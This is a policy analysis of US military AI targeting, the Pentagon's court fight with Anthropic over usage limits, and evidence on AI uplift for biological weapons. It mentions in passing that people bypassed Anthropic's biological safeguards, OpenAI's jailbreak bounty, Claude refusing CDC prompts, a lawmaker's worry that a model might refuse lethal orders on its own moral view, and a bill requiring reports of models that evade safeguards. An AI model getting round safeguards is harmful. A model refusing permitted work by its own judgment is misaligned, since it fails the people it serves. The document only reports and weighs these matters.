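Commanders also have reason to check AI recommendations, since they do not want to hit their own troops, kill civilians or waste missiles on the wrong building. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). She said the public often underestimates how cautious the US military is about new technology, and that human operators still make the crucial decisions. Toner lost her seat on OpenAI's board after a clash with its chief executive, so she is not a reflexive defender of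 the industry.

AI might give people more time to think. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that AI should take over mundane tasks and improve operators' judgment without replacing it. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between eight screens could spend that time checking who is in the building. Whether analysts do depends on what their commanders ask for. An unnamed Pentagon official told AP that the aim was to identify targets faster so that they could be struck faster. That would use up the time saved.

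Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command and the most senior officer AP quoted, was more cautious than Hegseth. He said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. But he said troops had to be "very careful" about how they brought AI into lethal operations, and that people must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it". The Pentagon could only show it had met that condition by testing.

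Some uses that officers describe show how AI can affect a decision without recommending anything. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators. This probably helped the operators by letting them see more. But the software also partly determined what they saw, and if it dropped an important caveat, they would have no way of knowing.

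### The case that approval can be empty

On 16 September 2026, five critics and scholars of military AI testified to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings on human rights but does not write legislation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists them as Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, ethicist Joseph Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch. It lists no serving Pentagon official. At the House hearing in May, Pentagon officials had testified and no critics or scholars had, so the two sides did not have to answer each other at either hearing.

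In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A person can approve every strike, as Hegseth said, and still have little influence over what the military hits, so the warning does not contradict him.

To properly check a target that AI recommends, the analyst approving it needs evidence independent of the software, such as a second sensor, an informant's report or a recent list of schools and hospitals. If a detection model labels a vehicle as a launcher and the analyst checks the label against the same blurred image, the analyst adds some experience but no new information. If a language model also wrote the summary of the intelligence, the analyst may be checking one model's output against another's.

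People also tend to trust machines too readily. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and says the pressure and speed of war can make it worse. Its main military example is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended targets in Gaza. According to press reports, operators often treated its recommendations as if a person had already made the decision. The Lantos Commission put one of those reports in its record. The reports are good reason for concern, but they are journalists' accounts of another country's forces, which may have different rules and training, and they do not measure how often American operators defer to Maven.

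Errors in such software are also hard for a reviewer to find. When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually find and fix a bug, while a detection model fails statistically. A tester may find that the model gets 5 labels in 100 wrong, but the analyst still won't know which 5, and the wrong ones can look as convincing as the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which accepts that there is a serious military case for autonomy, warns that nobody can reliably predict how these models will behave in conditions unlike their training.

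In Maven's early tests, according to Just Security, the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The current models are presumably better, and the percentages don't distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a bus as one. But they do show that Stanley's claim in May, that people and AI together make better decisions, is not automatically true. An analyst who used the software to catch what he would have missed could do better than 84%, while one who deferred to it would have scored 60%, or 30% in snow.

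A strike can be unlawful even if an AI model has labeled the target correctly. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A detection model gives a launcher the same label whether it is in a field or beside a full hospital, but striking it beside the hospital may be unlawful because of the danger to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that governments should have to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of these tools is lawful, and that the public should not have to rely on companies' assurances. That seems right, because only the government has the strike records.

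Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes much further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. This would stop the worst uses, but depending on what counts as a "basis", it could also stop software from flagging a school next to a target. Human Rights Watch also wants militaries to immediately disclose what role AI plays in their use of force, which is easier to defend than the moratorium.

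### What does the school strike in Minab show?

The worst known mistake of the Iran war was a US strike in February that hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media said the strike killed at least 168 children, according to KTVZ. Some Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had contributed to the mistake.

Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Just Security wrote in the summer that, according to the latest reporting, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. It also said the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If the reporting is correct, the strike is poor evidence that AI picks the wrong targets, because people apparently had the information they needed and went ahead.

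But the case also gives reason to doubt human approval as the main safeguard. A person was in a position to stop the strike, and a warning existed. Time, attention or willingness to delay may have been missing, and a faster campaign puts pressure on all three. The case does not show which was missing, or whether Maven affected the pace that day.

### One target every 4.2 minutes

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of one every 4.2 minutes, day and night. On the first day, US forces went after more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against xAI that the company's Grok model had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is an average of one target every 2.9 minutes.

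The military may have had more than 4.2 minutes to decide whether each target was lawful, because many teams can review targets at once. Planes may likewise land at a busy airport every two minutes, though each flight lasts much longer. The military may also have studied an air base for years before the war and needed only to confirm that nothing had changed. One decision may also cover twenty hangars at the same base.

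The time available for each target depends mainly on how many people share the work. The table shows how long reviewers could have spent on each target if they had reviewed all the targets in Iran during the war itself. The team sizes range from the 20 people in the Army's Maven exercises to the 2,000 in the older Iraq war unit. The table assumes that each person reviewed targets for ten hours a day.

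| Reviewers | Time per target on an average day (342 targets) | Time per target on the first day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 200 | 5.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 2,000 | 58 hours | 20 hours |

The team sizes are only illustrations. The Iran campaign was much larger than a corps exercise, and most of the 2,000 people in the older unit were probably not reviewing targets. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each have to look at every target, each of them gets about a third of the time shown. But the table does show a conflict between two claims that officials often make together, because the fewer people AI allows the military to use, the less time those people have for each target.

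### What evidence would settle the argument?

The number of reviewers and the actual time they spent on each target would be a start. An average could mislead, because reviewers who spent an hour on each of 900 old targets and ten seconds on each of 100 new ones would still average 54 minutes per target. The useful figure is the time spent on targets the software found during the war, especially those near civilians. Users select targets and order strikes within Maven, so its logs may already contain much of this information.

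The share of recommendations that reviewers rejected would also help, but only alongside the software's error rate, because a low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking. Suppose Maven makes 1,000 recommendations and reviewers reject 20. If 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, the reviewers may have caught them all. If 100 were wrong, they caught 20 at most and let at least 80 mistakes through.

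The Pentagon could use exercises to test whether analysts trust the software's recommendations too much. It would give two groups of analysts the same images, show only one group the recommendations, and make some of them wrong on purpose. If the group that sees the recommendations accepts more of the wrong targets, the difference measures how much the software misleads people. Running the test at 10 targets an hour and again at 60 would show how much speed matters. Analysts would have to do it during a long shift, because a twenty-minute test would not show whether they become less careful over time.

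Several senators have proposed parts of this. According to Just Security, Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon to show that an AI system used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. A bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Schiff's bill offers the better test of whether human approval is a meaningful check, because it would assess the analyst and the software together. None of the bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. The Senate committee has since added some rules on autonomy and AI to its draft of the NDAA, the annual defence law, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

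Tests before a war can't catch every problem, so the Pentagon also needs to find out which strikes went wrong. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards. Klasing has said that it is "undeniable" that the administration has weakened safeguards for civilians, according to Amnesty International USA. The cuts also hurt the Pentagon, because if Stanley is right that people and AI together make fewer mistakes, much of the evidence to prove it would come from the staff who investigate civilian deaths.

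## Can an AI company limit how the military uses its model?

At the Senate hearing on 30 April 2026, Hegseth also defended the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, whose Claude model was then running inside Maven. According to Bloomberg, he said the company would not accept the Pentagon's terms and compared its refusal to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". He called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "ideological lunatic". By then the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging that label in two courts.

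### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial product. Those rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, a Pentagon agency cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

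That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The dispute worsened that winter after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials began to doubt that they could count on Claude during an operation.

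On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

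### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the difference between them decided the court cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2011 NDAA | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
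| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Congress wrote the older law because the Pentagon was buying computer equipment from a global industry and feared that someone might hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems without the usual hearing. To do so, he must find that no milder measure would work and explain to congressional committees which ones he considered.

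Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

Hegseth's order in February went much further than either designation. A shipbuilder that used Claude only in its accounts department would have had to drop it, and the government later conceded that no statute gave him that power. The surviving order covers work on Pentagon contracts. Even on those contracts, a contractor doesn't have to remove Claude or certify that it has done so until a contracting officer requires it in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Firms that have built Claude into software they sell to the military still face a lot of work. Anthropic told Lin that, by its own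 estimate, the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Why two courts disagreed

Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that § 3252 applies to covert attacks, not to an open argument over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her best evidence was the timing, since nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument had reached the press. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

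The government's case also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models on Pentagon systems, the government argued instead that there was a risk a future version might arrive corrupted.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the 2018 law. It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a refusal mid-operation would cause deaths. It also thought the refused contract term, rather than Anthropic's advocacy, had led to the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft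 Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as also requiring malice, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

The majority's reading fits the words "any person", but it would in principle let the Pentagon use the same law against any leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat.

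*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the petition on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The order under the 2018 law stands unless the full court takes the case or the Supreme Court steps in.

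Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That appears to conflict with Lin's finding that the company had refused only two uses, and with RedState's report that it allowed weapons development.

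### Is Claude like a Boeing aircraft?

Hegseth's comparison to an aircraft maker is strongest as an argument about command. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. No commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call, and Hegseth would be right to refuse the same condition from an aircraft maker. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operational decisions.

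Anthropic ruled out one way of using its product, much as a manufacturer might warn that an aircraft will break up above a certain speed. It did not ask to choose targets. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough given the harm a mistake could do. Lin's summary of the emails gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far short Claude falls. The aircraft comparison is also imperfect, because an air force can ignore a speed limit at its own risk, whereas Anthropic wanted a binding promise.

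The surveillance limit doesn't fit the aircraft comparison as well. Anthropic did say that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. But its larger worry was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. A better model would increase that worry, even though it would ease the company's concern about weapons.

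Claude Gov resembles an aircraft in some ways that a chatbot on a company's website does not. Once the Pentagon has the model on its systems, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see what people type into it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which exist only in the contract.

The two products differ in their updates. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it, so the Pentagon can reject a version it distrusts. But an aircraft can serve for decades, while a language model falls behind its rivals within months. The Pentagon will want frequent replacements, and each may behave differently from the last. Any supplier's models would present this problem, and the government conceded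 to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic and the Pentagon each know only part of how the model fails. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and what went wrong in its own tests, but only the Pentagon can watch the model at work in a headquarters. At oral argument in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges saw this unpredictability as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. It is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of weapons that fire without human approval, which was one of the two things Anthropic had asked for.

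### Could a model refuse a lethal order?

Unlike an aircraft, a language model can refuse a task. At the House Oversight roundtable in April, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusions about "moral" behaviour, AP reported.

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the appeals court counted this in the Pentagon's favour. But the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

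McGuire's worry is about training more than contracts, because a model's refusals come from its training. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, Claude would still have had any refusals it had already learned. The clause could require the company to train them out, but the Pentagon would still have to check that this had worked. It could test any company's model by running thousands of realistic, lawful military requests before deployment and counting the refusals.

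A refusal matters more in some jobs than in others. If Claude declines a staff officer's request, the officer can see the problem and use another model or do the work by hand, but he may never notice a wrong answer that is well written. In a weapon operating on its own, nobody would be there to deal with a refusal or a wrong answer.

### Should Congress set the limits instead?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the designation, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. One can agree with that and still think the designation was excessive, because the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

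In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". One supplier's refusal therefore does little to stop the military from doing what it wants. A refusal may cause delay and draw attention to the issue, whereas a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, made this argument on democratic grounds to the House roundtable. He told members that constituents were looking "for you, not for companies, to step up and protect them". But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and federal law contains little about AI in weapons. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to write the guardrails. If he is right, limits like Anthropic's may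 be the only ones for some time. That is uncomfortable because no voter chose Amodei and the next company may set worse limits.

### What the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, addresses a narrower problem. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 8 October 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

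Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights and to training. They would also have to report suspected security incidents, theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they knew it was material.

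The security guidance that goes with these rules would be voluntary. A company would have to disclose a weak practice, but the guidance would not require it to improve that practice. The Pentagon could still use its buying power to press for changes.

The reports on model behaviour would help with the problem that the Boeing comparison misses, because the Pentagon would learn about failures that only the developer had seen. But the reports might not cover every important model. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms, and a model supplied that way might escape the rules if the $100 million threshold counts only direct deals. The duties Vincent describes would not settle the argument between Hegseth and Amodei, because they cover what companies must tell the Pentagon, not what the Pentagon may do with their models.

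## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

In July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could help people without training develop biological weapons. Some of the steps require a high level of expertise and knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", he said, according to TRT World. Anthropic had studied this with biosecurity experts and found that the AI tools of the time could "fill in some of these steps".

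Amodei called AI's ability to help someone build a biological weapon a "medium-term" risk, not a present one. His written statement put it two to three years away, which meant between July 2025 and July 2026. He warned that unless companies and governments added safeguards, models might by then fill in all the missing steps, and many more people could carry out a large attack.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said he wanted to use it "to write laws". More than three years later, Congress has not given any agency broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

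Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that other specialists, from institutions including OpenAI and RAND, thought the language models of that time did not make a bioweapon more likely, partly because there was too little data to train them on. Researchers have since tested much better models, mostly with exams and once with novices in a laboratory.

### More attackers, or a worse attack

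Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Inglesby directs, testified on the subject before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 17 December 2025. Her written statement, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025), describes two risks that come from different kinds of AI.

Language models could let more people attempt an attack. They can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed and help plan the next one, which could make up for training that an attacker lacks. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much AI adds to a person's ability to do harm, compared with other available means. A chatbot that repeats a textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook and understands it.

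Biological AI models could make the worst attack worse, which specialists describe as "raising the ceiling of harm". These models learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences or the shapes of proteins. Some work much like a chatbot, in that they learn to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA and can then write new stretches. A scientist might use a biological model to design a harmless virus that carries a gene therapy into a patient's cells. Pannu warned that the same model could help design a more dangerous virus, perhaps one that existing vaccines would not stop.

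A language model might enable a terrorist group to make a biological weapon that experts already know how to make, while a biological model might enable an expert to make one that nobody has made before. Judging the first risk requires knowing what stops unskilled people now and whether a language model removes that obstacle. The second risk depends on whether the biological model's designs work.

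Inglesby made a similar distinction to the Senate in 2023, and *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), still treats general-purpose models and biological AI tools separately. But Pannu pointed out that the two kinds of AI are starting to work together. Most biological models are research tools for specialists who know how to run them and read the results. An AI agent that can write code may do part of that work for someone without those skills.

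The companies behind the leading language models test how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. They also train the models to refuse questions about designing, making or spreading one, but to answer most other questions about biology. The companies can report their test results to CAISI, the government's testing centre, but no federal law requires them to. By contrast, developers of biological models often release them without even a basic safety assessment, according to Pannu.

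### What can an exam show?

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed, so they use indirect tests. The cheapest is giving the AI model an exam. Pannu cited seven such exams that involve biology.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result, according to Pannu |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer very hard science questions that a web search will not settle | The latest models beat human experts |
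| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer questions on virology, including practical know-how and images | Some models beat expert virologists |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Reason through expert questions in more than 100 subjects | Below human experts, but much better than two years earlier |
| LAB-Bench | Read figures, search databases and interpret DNA and protein sequences | Steady improvement |
| BioLLMBench | Answer questions and write code for analysing biological data | Close to the maximum on knowledge, weaker on tasks with many steps |
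| ABC-Bench | Design DNA fragments and run laboratory robots | The best models beat most human experts |
| BixBench | Analyse biological data as an independent agent | Far from replacing a human analyst |

The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest to what Amodei described in 2023. It includes questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. Götting and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, reported that virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

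This is strong evidence that language models have absorbed some knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do with it. The model got more than half of the questions wrong. A virologist might spot many of those errors, but a beginner would have no way to tell a good answer from a confidently worded wrong one and could lose weeks acting on the mistake.

ABC-Bench comes closer to physical work. It found that code written by a model would run in a real laboratory. When a robot handles the samples, the user's manual skill matters less and the quality of the instructions matters more. Robotic laboratories are becoming more common. Some companies already rent theirs out over the internet, and Pannu noted that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had just announced a $47 million federal contract to build a fully autonomous one. Few individuals own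 such equipment, though, and a company that rents it out can check what its customers are doing.

BixBench came out in March 2025, so its results were already nine months old when Pannu cited them at the hearing. The best model it tested answered only about 17% of the open questions correctly. This low score shows that skill at exams and skill at independent research can differ widely. But developers have replaced their leading models several times since the paper came out, so the score is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

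All seven tests also examine the model alone. Uplift is a change in what a person can do, so measuring it requires a test that includes people.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In a study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned each person to work with language models or with the internet only. Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups started with similar talent and patience, so a large gap in their results would probably be due to the models.

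People with language models were no more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks than people with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial can rule out only a large effect. On a standard calculation from those counts, the true completion rate with language models could be from about a fifth of the rate without them to nearly three times that rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most beginners competent technicians, but the models might still have doubled a small chance of success.

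The researchers also looked at the separate tasks, where more people succeeded, which gave them more to compare. They estimated that language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have either reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without. Hong and colleagues made the 1.4 estimate after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the completion rate they had set out to measure. The models still most likely gave a modest benefit.

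### Why a model can pass the exam when its user fails at the bench

An exam supplies the question, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which detail matters and describe it to the model. If he leaves out the detail that explains the failure, even a model that answers exam questions very well may give him the wrong advice. An experienced virologist would do better with the same model because she knows what to ask.

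Laboratory work also takes practice. A person can read correct instructions for handling cells and still contaminate them. A chatbot can describe the technique and diagnose some mistakes afterwards, but the user has to repeat the technique until it works.

Exam scores also do not show which steps of a project a model helps with, and this matters when some steps are much harder than others. Suppose a project has three steps, and a beginner has an 80% chance at each of the first two but a 10% chance at the third. He will finish about 6% of the time. A model that made the first two steps certain would raise that only to 10%, because he would still usually fail at the third. A model that helped with the third step could make a much bigger difference.

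In his opening statement at the June 2026 hearing on frontier models, Ogles warned that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor through "the hardest steps" of building a biological weapon, according to the text EIN Presswire published. This is a stronger claim than Amodei's, which was about "some of these steps". It may be true of newer models, but Ogles gave no evidence for it in the statement. If the hardest steps are physical, a high score on a virology test doesn't show it either.

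The trial also has limits. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist who lacked one specialised skill might gain much more from the same model. It tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public. A real attacker might also have more time, more money and several partners, but would have to obtain dangerous materials and work in secret, which the volunteers did not have to do.

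### How did Amodei's forecast turn out?

Amodei was right that language models would acquire rare practical knowledge. The scores on the Virology Capabilities Test came out in April 2025, a few months before the period he gave began. They are hard to reconcile with the view that models know only what is in textbooks.

He also warned that models might fill in all the missing steps. The trial is evidence against this, at least for novices in mid-2025, when the period his warning covered began. No similar public test exists for mid-2026, when that period ended, and the models had improved a good deal by then.

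His warning was also about what might happen without safeguards, which Anthropic, OpenAI and others have since built. This makes the forecast difficult to disprove. It could be right even if models that could help an attacker refuse to, or if no attacks happen, because few people may want to carry one out. The most useful evidence is therefore how the models perform in tests with their safeguards switched off.

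Developers, including Anthropic, run tests of that kind. Anthropic sets capability thresholds in advance and tightens its safeguards when a model reaches one. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help with known weapons, and Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached it. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it in their June 2026 system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks.

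The wording for the first threshold is cautious. A company can treat a threshold as reached when it cannot show that the model falls short of it. That is sensible for a danger of this size, but it does not prove that a novice could now build a weapon. According to the system card, however, Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. These attackers may already have a laboratory and trained staff, so they can act on good advice that a beginner could not use. If so, a null result among novices is compatible with a serious warning about skilled groups, and the usual focus on amateurs with chatbots may be misplaced.

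Outsiders have reason to be careful with these judgments because Anthropic designs the tests, runs them and decides what counts as reaching a threshold. It wants to sell the model and to be seen as the careful company, and these motives could bias its judgment in opposite directions. An independent laboratory trial would be more convincing, but a trial with people takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

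The safeguards sometimes fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its models' biological safeguards, including measures to keep out users from certain parts of the world. Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. The case is evidence of how well the safeguards work, but it is little evidence of how many people want to make a weapon. It also shows how hard misuse is to recognise, since a scientist with a legitimate project and a skilled attacker may ask similar questions.

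OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. The prize is a cheap way to find weaknesses before an attacker does. But it cannot measure uplift, meaning how much AI helps someone make a weapon, because a person who gets a forbidden answer from a model still has to make the weapon.

### Do AI-designed organisms work?

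Some biological models have already produced designs that work. In Pannu's main example, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. They built about 300 of the designs in a laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of the new viruses reproduced better in the laboratory than their natural relative.

The sixteen working viruses show that DNA written by a model can function once someone builds it, which was previously open to dispute. Pannu called the work a proof of concept for how AI will be used to design pathogens.

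Designing a pandemic virus would be much harder, however. The bacteriophage the researchers started from has a tiny genome, and biologists have studied it for decades. A virus that spreads among people has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another, and a design could fail at any of these steps. About 95% of the bacteriophage designs failed. A professional laboratory can test 300 harmless viruses to find the 16 that work, but an attacker would find it harder to test 300 dangerous ones and would have to avoid infecting himself.

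A Congressional Research Service brief says that AI-generated biological designs "may not be viable", and that someone has to build and test a design before anyone knows whether it is useful or dangerous. It also says that some people think developers exaggerate what AI can do in biology.

The bioengineer Drew Endy gave senators another reason for doubt in July 2026, though his testimony was about competition with China, not weapons. Endy (2026) wrote in *Measures for Victory* that there is still no natural living cell in which scientists understand every molecule essential to its life. He proposed that Congress track how complex a biological system engineers can build on demand and have work the first time, which suggests that this is not yet routine. He also mentioned that a colleague in Minnesota had just announced a synthetic cell "just barely capable of growth and division".

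Endy's point applies less to viruses, which are far simpler than cells and rely on the cells they infect for most of the machinery they need. Making and testing many versions can also let a designer succeed without fully understanding the system, as King and colleagues did with the bacteriophages. The question is how many attempts a dangerous design would take, and whether better models will reduce that number.

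Pannu accepted much of this. She wrote that current biological models have "significant performance limitations" and that a model able to design many kinds of working viruses might exist in the future. She differs from the sceptics mainly about when to act. She wants safety assessments before such a model exists, because it will be too late once its developers publish it, as they have published earlier ones. She also thinks only a narrow group of advanced biological models needs oversight, so most researchers would be little affected if she were wrong about the danger.

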